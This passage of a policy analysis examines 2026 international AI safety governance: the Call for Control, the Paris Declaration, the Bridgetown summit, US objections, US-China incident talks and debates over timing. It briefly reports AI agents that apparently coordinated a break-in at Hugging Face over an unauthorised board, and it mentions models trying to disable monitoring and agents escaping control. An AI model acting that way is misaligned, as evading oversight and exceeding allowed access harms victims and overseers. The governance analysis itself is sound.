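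The signatories made three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region can obtain trusted evaluations. UN member states should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when models cross capability thresholds.

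Such a threshold might be a model's ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. If a developer or an institute found that a new model could do this, the institution would bring governments together immediately instead of waiting for the next summit. The signatories have not said who would choose the thresholds or how inspectors would get access. They asked states only to explore the idea, although press reports described a demand for a UN watchdog.

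The first demand also has a gap, because the leaders addressed it to companies without promising to pass the laws that would make testing mandatory. No company signed, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India didn't either. The signatories could regulate what developers sell in their countries, but had little authority over where developers build it.

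### The Paris Declaration

Three of those absent governments and several leading developers signed a different text seven weeks later. It came out of a meeting on 9 November, where Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The French presidency (Élysée) published the text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government called it a declaration.

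Early counts of the signatories differ. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. By 23 November, Macron was claiming 18 heads of state and government and 11 "AI leaders". Five of the original nine governments had also signed the Call for Control.

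The first commitment is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It should cover loss of control and dangerous misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The signatories see a role for the institute network in making tests comparable, and agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format. This could fix a weakness of the Hiroshima reports, which outsiders struggled to compare. But the Paris signatories have yet to write the framework or decide what level of danger is unacceptable.

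The second commitment concerns responsibility. Companies must follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, and those authorities should oversee them. Developers also promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise covers a period when outsiders usually cannot see a model, and it goes further than the Council of Europe's convention, which mostly leaves out unreleased systems. Governments recognised that the law should make clear who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders.

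The promise on independent evaluation is weaker. Developers commit to support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in ways consistent with existing arrangements. A company that now lets outsiders test for a few days before release could say it already complies.

The third commitment is to share information and warnings. Signatories want to classify incidents the same way and report serious cyber incidents, failures of control, and warning signs of either. One such sign would be a model that repeatedly tries to disable its monitoring in a test but has not yet succeeded. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers. The signatories agreed only to explore whether to create a permanent mechanism for exchanging warnings.

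Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists China, Google and Meta as absent, and reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA criticised the text as too weak. Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu had all signed at Seoul two years earlier, and xAI and Zhipu are not on the Dutch list either. The Paris text therefore covers fewer of the leading developers than the Seoul commitments did, although it includes more on incidents and shutdown.

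### Bridgetown and the one-year deadline

The Paris signatories were mostly rich countries. Two weeks later, on 23 November, Barbados and the UN held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for more than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and civil society. The organisers wanted to narrow the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' ability to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

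In its Call to Action, the summit asks governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of processors to give every country a basic level of computing power. Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the Call for Control, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

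António Guterres went further than the summit's text, asking UN members to negotiate a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that could not carry it out on their own. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and minimum oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

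The Hiroshima Process took seven months, which suggests that a year is enough for a voluntary text, but a year is hardly enough for a treaty. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline. Governments can meet several times in 2027, including at the UN Dialogue in May, the Geneva summit in June and the G20, where the UK wants to raise international AI norms during its presidency, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The G20 would bring in both the United States and China, which the autumn coalitions failed to do.

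The two powers have both signed only the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which committed anyone to a particular safety practice.

| Text | Governments | Companies | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | None | Both signed |
| Seoul company commitments (2024) | None | 16 at launch | Companies from both signed |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | About 60 | None | China only |
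| New Delhi declaration (2026) | 86 countries | None | Both signed |
| Call for Control (September 2026) | 20 countries and the European Commission | None | Neither signed |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Nine at signing | Nine at signing | Neither signed |

### Can promises outlast the host?

The summits have no permanent secretariat, and no one in the summit process is responsible for checking whether companies kept the promises they made in Seoul. Each host chooses the guests and the agenda, then hands over to a government with other priorities. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), Swiss ministries are preparing the Geneva summit, with Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as coordinator. The main event will cost an estimated 6 million francs.

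A summit's agenda can shift even under one host. In November 2025 the Swiss government planned to make human rights one focus of the summit, according to S-GE's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), but the two priorities it announced in August 2026 do not mention human rights. Rösti was still calling for AI governance firmly grounded in human rights a month before that announcement.

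Defenders of the series can answer that some of the work continues between summits. The institute network and the safety report survived several changes of host, and the Paris signatories explicitly built on the Hiroshima and Seoul texts. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider promises to build on the results of all four earlier summits and bring other forums together. A wider agenda also helps explain why 86 countries signed in New Delhi, far more than at Bletchley.

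The institutes can preserve test methods, which eases the worry about lost expertise, but they have no mandate to pursue a company that breaks its promises. Governments could give that task to OECD staff, who already collect reports under the Hiroshima code, without creating a new organisation. So far, the Paris signatories have promised a "structured framework for cooperation" without naming its staff, budget or next meeting.

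Separate coalitions also let developers choose the least demanding text. Governments could prevent this by using the same tests and the same form for reporting incidents across all the texts, which is roughly the purpose of the first and third Paris commitments.

### When companies help write the rules

Companies that sign a safety text usually have a say in its wording. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, argued in September that developers had already lost control of their products and could not regulate themselves. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he demands licences before development and release, liability for companies and executives, a halt to the most dangerous work, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. A promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate" looks very weak compared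 with these demands.

There is still good reason to include developers, because they know which tests are feasible, hold the evidence about near misses, and are the only ones who can shut down a model inside their own data centres. A government that waits for a licensing law goes without their help until the law passes. Public promises can also help later legislation, because a company will struggle to call a duty impossible after claiming to fulfil it voluntarily.

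The danger is that the voluntary text becomes the most that governments ever ask for. Macron suggested a remedy at Bridgetown, which was to make companies accept the Paris principles before they can enter markets. If several large economies did this, Google and Meta could not avoid the principles by declining to sign. But the declaration does not include this condition, and imposing it would require national or EU law.

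### What coalitions do well and badly

Coalitions act quickly. The Call for Control appeared about two months after the Hugging Face attack, and the Paris Declaration about four months after. No other forum considered so far has produced shared promises from governments and developers as quickly after an incident, though the coalitions' promises did not need ratification.

Coalitions of willing states and companies include some of the parties whose conduct must change, but not enough of them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in Paris, so the text could affect some of the most capable models even without Washington's support. However, neither of the two governments with authority over most frontier developers has joined, and a promise from OpenAI does not restrain its competitors.

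The institutes also give the coalitions more practical testing expertise than the UN panel or the Council of Europe has. Access to models remains voluntary and uneven. The Paris signatories' plan for a public store of test methods and results would help countries without an institute, such as Sierra Leone, but it would not entitle them to examine a model themselves.

Follow-up is poor. None of these texts is binding. The Paris signatories set no date for reporting back, although the companies that signed in Seoul had accepted a deadline for publishing their frameworks.

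The people affected have little say because hosts decide whom to invite. Small states got a better hearing at Bridgetown, and the promises on whistleblowers and cross-border liability could eventually help people harmed by a model. For now, neither autumn text mentions human rights or gives those people anywhere to complain.

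## The case for leaving it to the leading AI powers: American objections and the US–China talks

The United States signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration, and its government doesn't see this as a problem to fix. American officials want nations to govern AI themselves and to cooperate with partners they choose. Some people who would welcome global rules still want Washington and Beijing to talk to each other first, because they think a safety norm will have little effect until both governments accept it.

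### Washington's objections to global governance

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally or govern it worldwide, according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that he wanted a system based on national independence and sovereignty, which he contrasted with "bureaucratic management".

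In September 2026, Kratsios argued that AI's rapid development was no reason to restrict it through international controls, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026). President Trump attacked the idea more bluntly in the week that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the UN to ask for oversight, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. In his speech to the General Assembly, Trump also announced that his government would now call AI "super intelligence", according to Digital Journal's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026).

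The case against central control is stronger than its slogans make it sound. If one country writes a bad testing rule, its neighbours can see the damage and avoid copying it, but a bad global rule leaves no country outside it for comparison and may be very hard to repeal. Voters also can't replace the staff of an international agency, as they can a government that regulates badly.

Giving rivals a say has practical dangers too. An international inspector would need to know which tricks get past a model's safeguards, and a government that distrusts the inspector's home country has good reason to withhold that information.

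Whether shared rules would slow innovation depends on the rule. Several weeks of mandatory testing would delay a release, but a duty to warn other governments about an escaped AI agent would cause no delay and take very little effort. The risk of slowing innovation therefore can't justify rejecting every international norm.

Harm that crosses borders can justify international controls, though Kratsios is right that speed alone doesn't. Australia could not have kept an OpenAI agent out of its health statistics by regulating Australian developers more strictly. The principle of national independence also appeals less to countries that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June because of an American order.

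Trump himself made an exception in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would develop an AI system to help verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had its own inspectors. He added that the UN could play a constructive role in particular projects. His administration therefore seems willing to accept international checks when the subject is narrow and the United States supplies the technology.

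### What the United States builds instead

American diplomats say they support cooperation with "like-minded nations" on approaches that encourage innovation, fit American values and counter authoritarian models. The largest result is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 and which had 24 signatories by June 2026. Its declaration covers the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members promise to coordinate investment and keep sensitive technology away from countries they distrust.

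The United States and 34 other nations have also issued a non-binding statement on an AI Opportunity Partnership, whose name suggests that it is mainly about growth. In November 2026, nine governments agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. "Safeguard" here refers to securing the technology against China, not to preventing AI from harming people.

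This kind of security helps somewhat with safety. A thief who copies a model can strip out its safeguards, so governments that help developers protect their data centres also make misuse less likely. But a member of Pax Silica could keep its promises on supply chains and still let a company release a model that no outsider had tested, or sell it to a police force that tracks peaceful protesters. If Washington wants these partnerships to replace global safety rules, it will have to add rules on how developers test models and what buyers may do with them.

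### Why computing power gives two countries a veto

The United States has 75% of the capacity of the largest supercomputers, and China has 15%. If both refused to limit the training of dangerous models, an agreement among all other countries to do so would cover only the remaining 10%.

The United States and China each also have a reason to wait for the other, since a rival could use any delay to catch up or pull ahead. *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (PBS News, 2026) adds in its headline that each sees the other as the problem. A promise that both make at once could remove part of this fear, and only these two governments can make it.

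The American lead is smaller in other respects than in computing power, however. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites Stanford's AI Index on a popular ranking in which people compare two models' answers. The best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464, so users would prefer the American answer only about 55% of the time. The commentary also reports that Chinese models now process about three times as much text as American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. A year earlier, American models had 76% of the traffic. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, but Chinese models took the lead there even though China has a fifth of America's computing power.

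Some AI norms can matter without the support of both the United States and China. Norway, for example, can require human review of welfare decisions whether or not either country agrees. Limits on what developers may build, however, might matter only if both powers accept them.

### What the two governments agreed in September

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed to resume the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. The former American officials in Chow's article supported the talks because Washington could learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Presumably Chinese officials hope to learn the same about the United States.

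Negotiators discussed AI alongside trade in New York on 20 September, and Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit three days later. On the morning of his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi used the visit to call for safeguards that keep AI under human control.

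They nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel through which each government could contact the other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are almost identical. The White House called the subject "super intelligence" and wanted the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese government called it AI and said "in November". The two countries' armed forces also agreed to sign a memorandum on communicating in a crisis, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

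Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it's unclear what would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Two days after the summit, Huxiu described the channel as still only a concept, with no agreement on who decides whether a threat to national security is serious. If each government decides for itself, it can stay silent about its own failures while demanding explanations for the other's.

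Huxiu also recounts a case that shows why someone might want such a channel. According to a CNN report of 18 September, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to examine the movements of a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst realised the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has linked the case to the agreement.

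A channel could have helped in the minutes after the chatbot's mistake, by letting Washington explain the aircraft or ask about the cargo before anyone boarded the ship. It would not have caught the mistake itself, because the Americans believed the chatbot.

### What came out of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, in a speech in New York, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An exchange on testing would have been a real advance, because the network of safety institutes doesn't include China.

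The main reported result was an agreement between Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described to CNBC (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). This would extend a promise from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

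How far it extends that promise depends on which of Bessent's statements one follows. He first spoke of "any military decisions", and later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a commander launched an attack and left hundreds of drones to choose their own targets, that would break the broader version of the pledge but comply with the narrower one.

China's official account is vaguer. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) gives the state news agency Xinhua's account, in which Xi calls for coordination against AI's security risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. It does not mention a military pledge, and it describes Trump as favouring cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Until the governments publish an agreed text, it is safer to treat the pledge as an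 American official's description of a conversation.

The more dramatic claim that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI deserves even less weight. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a news aggregator, quotes Trump telling NBC that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". He also said the leaders "didn't get into the definition". The phrase "minimum guardrails" doesn't appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report on Bessent's interview. On the same day, Trump repeated to the Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

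None of these accounts shows whether the dialogue held its November round, whether anyone exchanged test methods, or whether the incident channel is open.

The talks have survived some serious quarrels. In early September, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, but Chinese negotiators still came to New York. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. The meeting went ahead, though the analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new restrictions to strain relations. The negotiators have kept chip controls out of the AI talks, which probably helps, but it means they are not discussing the dispute most likely to end the talks.

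### Who and what the talks leave out

Human rights are absent from the published September texts and from the accounts of Shenzhen. Both governments want to avoid an accident that leads to war, which doesn't require them to discuss how each treats its own citizens. The phrase "under human control" also doesn't rule out repression, since a police chief who uses AI to find and arrest critics has the system under human control.

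Other countries have no part in the talks, although an escaped agent or a new cyberattack could easily reach them first. The September agreement does not oblige Washington or Beijing to pass on a warning to them.

The public learns about the talks mainly from short official statements and from what Bessent chooses to say on television. Some secrecy is sensible, because describing an unfixed weakness in public also alerts attackers to it. But the definition of an incident, the deadline for a warning and the number of warnings each year would be of almost no use to attackers. Publishing them would let legislators and journalists see whether the channel works.

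### The hotline of 1963

Supporters of the talks can accept these gaps and answer that agreements between rivals have to start small. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency occurs. The usual comparison is with the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union settled narrow technical matters before they limited their weapons.

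The closest precedent is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader. The two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link in June 1963. Less than two months later, they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Limits on long-range missiles followed in 1972.

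The hotline proved useful in its own right. In 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the Liberty, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US planes heading for the area were going to investigate. An AI channel might have done something similar for the Chinese cargo ship. The test ban also shows that outsiders can gain from a deal they didn't negotiate, since it reduced radioactive fallout everywhere.

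It's much less clear that the hotline led to the treaty. Negotiations on a test ban had begun in 1958, and fear after the missile crisis pushed both governments towards the hotline and the treaty. The treaty was also easier to check than most AI rules would be, because each side could detect explosions in the atmosphere from far away. The two governments left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. Training a dangerous model inside an ordinary data centre is more like an underground test.

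The channel itself differs in two further ways. American and Soviet leaders controlled their own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier models and are usually the first to know when something goes wrong. A government can warn its rival only after the company has reported the problem. The other side must also be willing to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon.

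The precedent therefore supports opening the channel, which would take little effort and could prevent a disaster. It is much weaker evidence that broader limits on AI will follow.

### How far two governments can get alone

Direct talks between the United States and China include the two governments whose conduct matters most, and no other forum brings them together without an audience or many other members. The American partnerships include only the United States. Neither arrangement gives developers a formal role, so each government would still have to turn its promises into binding rules for its companies.

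The two governments agreed on a channel only four months after deciding to revive the talks, which is quick by diplomatic standards. They saved time by postponing the definitions, which engineers and officials will find the hardest part to negotiate.

The American government, at least, has expertise to draw on, because its testing centre has agreements with five leading developers. But the treasury secretary has led the talks, and neither government has said which technical staff would compare test methods or handle a warning outside working hours. Sharing methods is also risky, because a good test of whether a model can break into a power grid partly reveals how to do it.

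Follow-up depends on the two presidents. They have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and these meetings give officials frequent deadlines. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that there will never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". An agreement that rests on the two leaders' friendship may not last after either leaves office. Nothing published so far gives either government a way to check what the other tells it.

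People affected by AI cannot take part in the US–China channel. A Kenyan hospital that loses its records to an escaped AI agent could not use it, and neither could an American or Chinese citizen whom the police have wrongly identified. They would need a national court or one of the wider forums, most of which the American government opposes or ignores.

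## Is the time for setting norms running out?

Every forum considered so far has put off at least one hard decision, such as how much danger is unacceptable or what counts as an incident. The delay does little harm if governments will still have the same choices later, but António Guterres doubts that they will. When the UN's scientific panel published its report in July 2026, he told governments "do not wait" and said that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say governments and people would have (UN News, 2026).

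People who agree with him give four reasons. AI models improve faster than governments negotiate. Companies build their work around early standards and then resist changing them. Political support for new rules comes and goes. And countries with little AI of their own may lose bargaining power as the leaders pull further ahead. These reasons make different norms urgent, and the evidence for some is much better than for others, but people who warn of a "closing window" often don't distinguish between them.

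### Models improve faster than governments negotiate

Patrick, Singer and Velasco (2026) write in *Global Guardrails for Agentic AI* that advances in AI agents are "rapidly outpacing governance responses". The Council of Europe's convention shows how long such responses can take. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU became the first to ratify it just over 20 months later.

A common measure of agents' progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty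 and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Dividing 20.3 months by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before the first ratification.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 20.3 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.9 | About 7-fold |
| 4 months | 5.1 | About 34-fold |
| 3.6 months | 5.6 | About 50-fold |

METR's measurements over a slightly later period fall within this range. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, also 20 months later. The comparison is loose because METR used newer, harder tasks for the second figure.

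The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. This changed the estimated doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The uncertainty about human times is considerable for long tasks, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others.

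A model that can complete tasks 50 times longer also isn't necessarily 50 times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Ramez Naam raises a more basic objection, that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times those OpenAI's models managed in real work, and 41 times those Google's models managed. Part of the reason may be that office work often lacks the clear right answers of benchmark tasks. Epoch AI's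 *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

Naam's objection is a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run a ministry. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because breaking into a network is also a task with a clear result.

None of this makes the convention out of date, because it specifies no capability level. Its duty to test a system "where appropriate" applies equally to an agent that can work for an hour and one that can work for a day. But the details that regulators need to check whether the testing was done properly go out of date quickly. The UN panel reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A rule written in January 2025 that required extra safeguards for models scoring above 50% would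 have covered no models at first, but would have covered the best ones in 2026.

Negotiators can handle this by putting the general duty in a treaty and the numbers in an annex that is easier to change. The Montreal Protocol works roughly this way. If its parties can't reach consensus on faster cuts to a chemical the treaty already covers, a two-thirds majority can impose them on every party without ratification. The parties first used this procedure in 1990, 18 months after the protocol entered into force. An amendment to the AI convention, by contrast, takes effect only once every party accepts it. Fast progress in AI is therefore a stronger reason to make treaties easy to amend than to conclude them early.

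A late start still harms people, whatever the doubling time. If a faulty AI system stops a woman's welfare benefits, the convention can't help her until it has entered into force and her country has joined.

### When early standards become hard to change

Railways are a well-documented case of lock-in, where a standard survives because so many people have already built around it. George Stephenson took his track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from colliery wagonways in the north-east of England. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose about 7 feet for the Great Western Railway, and his trains were faster in trials held for a government commission in 1845. The commission still recommended Stephenson's width, largely because Britain already had about 1,900 miles of it and only 274 miles of Brunel's. In 1846 Parliament required Stephenson's width for most new passenger lines, and the Great Western finished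 converting its track in 1892.

Something similar could happen to AI safety tests. Suppose governments agree on an incident form that covers only harm after a model's release. Developers would design their databases and train their staff around it, and new companies would copy the established ones. If governments later wanted reports on unreleased models too, every company would have a reason to object.

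But a form is much easier to replace than a railway, and the OECD replaced its questionnaire for AI developers after 15 months. Legal definitions are probably harder to change. The EU's AI Act and the convention share a definition of an AI system, so a government that found a serious flaw in it would have to persuade legislators and treaty parties to act together.

Lock-in is a reason to set norms early only if the early text is good, because a poor definition lasts just as long as a sound one. But companies set their own standards while governments wait. The UN panel notes that leading developers already restrict the release of models that exceed the developers' own risk thresholds, without standard evaluation or outside verification. If governments wait too long, these private thresholds may become the norm.

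### The Hugging Face break-in

Some political deadlines are already scheduled. The UN's Global Dialogue is authorized for only one more session, and the scientific panel has a three-year mandate, as Tanner and colleagues note. Support can also weaken after a law passes. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

The timing of public alarm is harder to predict. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face. This gave governments a concrete example of the loss of control they had been discussing since the Bletchley summit.

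Diplomats produced a good deal in the months that followed. The UN panel's brief on the attack, the Call for Control, the Security Council's briefing on AI safety and the US–China agreement on an incident channel came in September. The Paris Declaration and Guterres's call for a global framework came in November.

The UN panel's brief has the clearest connection with the break-in, which it describes in detail. The other initiatives came after the break-in, but it is harder to show that they came because of it. The US and China had already decided in May to resume their talks, and Macron had announced a platform for democracies in June. The break-in may have changed the content of these initiatives. The Paris signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and report failures of control, both of which would have helped in July.

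The alarm did not change Washington's position. At the Security Council, Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. There is also little sign yet that the alarm has faded, partly because of further incidents, such as the one Australia's prime minister disclosed on the day of that meeting, but four and a half months is too short a time to tell.

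### How fast treaties followed Chernobyl

The nuclear accident at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 is the most encouraging precedent for acting after a shock. Soviet officials said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, five months after the accident, governments adopted two treaties at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. The notification treaty entered into force a month later.

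Governments could move this fast because IAEA experts had already done much of the work. In 1984 and 1985, after the accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, they had written non-binding guidelines on assistance and on the exchange of information. Negotiators turned these into treaty text in about four weeks. The notification treaty also needed only three countries to join before it entered into force, and a government could commit itself by signature alone if its own law allowed it.

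Rules on how to run reactors safely took far longer. Governments adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, and it entered into force in 1996. It contains general duties and a system of review by other countries, but no detailed technical limits. Governments were evidently much more willing to promise to warn other countries of an accident than to accept rules on their own power stations.

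By comparison, the response to the Hugging Face break-in has been quick but weak. Governments and companies had a voluntary text within four months, but no one is negotiating a binding duty to warn others. The break-in was also a much smaller shock than Chernobyl, which killed people and contaminated farmland across Europe, and many more countries had reactors or lay downwind of them than have frontier developers.

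Chernobyl may also be an unusually good case. The gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984, but governments did not adopt an international convention on preventing major industrial accidents until 1993, and few countries have joined it. A shock seems to help most when a draft and a suitable organisation are ready. For AI, the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's guidelines would be an agreed form for reporting incidents. Governments could base it on the OECD's existing database of AI incidents and finish it before the next serious incident.

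### Who loses bargaining power by waiting

Guterres's warning about losing a say is partly about power. According to the UN panel, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. The panel adds that developers increasingly need access to frontier models to build the next generation. If so, developers who are ahead could use their lead to extend it, and a country that is behind today might have nothing to offer in a negotiation five years from now.

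However, these figures cover only one point in time, and the argument depends on a trend. Concentration also gives some outsiders leverage. The panel lists both ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC among the companies with at least 80% of the world market for their step in the supply chain. The EU's influence comes largely from its customers, whom it will still have if its share of computing power falls.

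The history of nuclear weapons even suggests that a narrower gap can make agreement easier. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. The two countries did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. If Chinese developers continue to close the gap with American ones, the United States may become more interested in mutual limits.

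The argument is strongest for countries that have neither a large market nor a vital supplier. A country like Barbados will probably be in a weaker position as its hospitals and banks come to rely on foreign models. Such countries have good reason to agree on common purchasing conditions before they sign long contracts separately.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the case for waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty with early rules in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily but don't know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time they understand the effects, businesses and users depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. The UN panel's "evidence dilemma" is much the same problem.

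Some early AI rules have already fallen behind the technology. Under a provision that EU negotiators agreed in late 2023, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers have since made models more capable by giving them more computing power when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't measure. The European Commission can change the threshold and add other criteria without a new law, but a treaty with the same number in its main text would be much harder to fix.

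Early rules can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites for *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). In the week after the EU's data-protection law took effect in 2018, the sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Because the sites tended to keep the largest suppliers, the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the overall effect disappeared by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising. Expensive safety tests could have a similar effect on AI, although a rule that applies only to frontier models would spare most small firms.

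Some earlier warnings are too vague to check. In September 2024, The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* put "Too late?" above its account of the UN advisers' proposals, but gave no date by which it would be too late. Two other warnings included deadlines.

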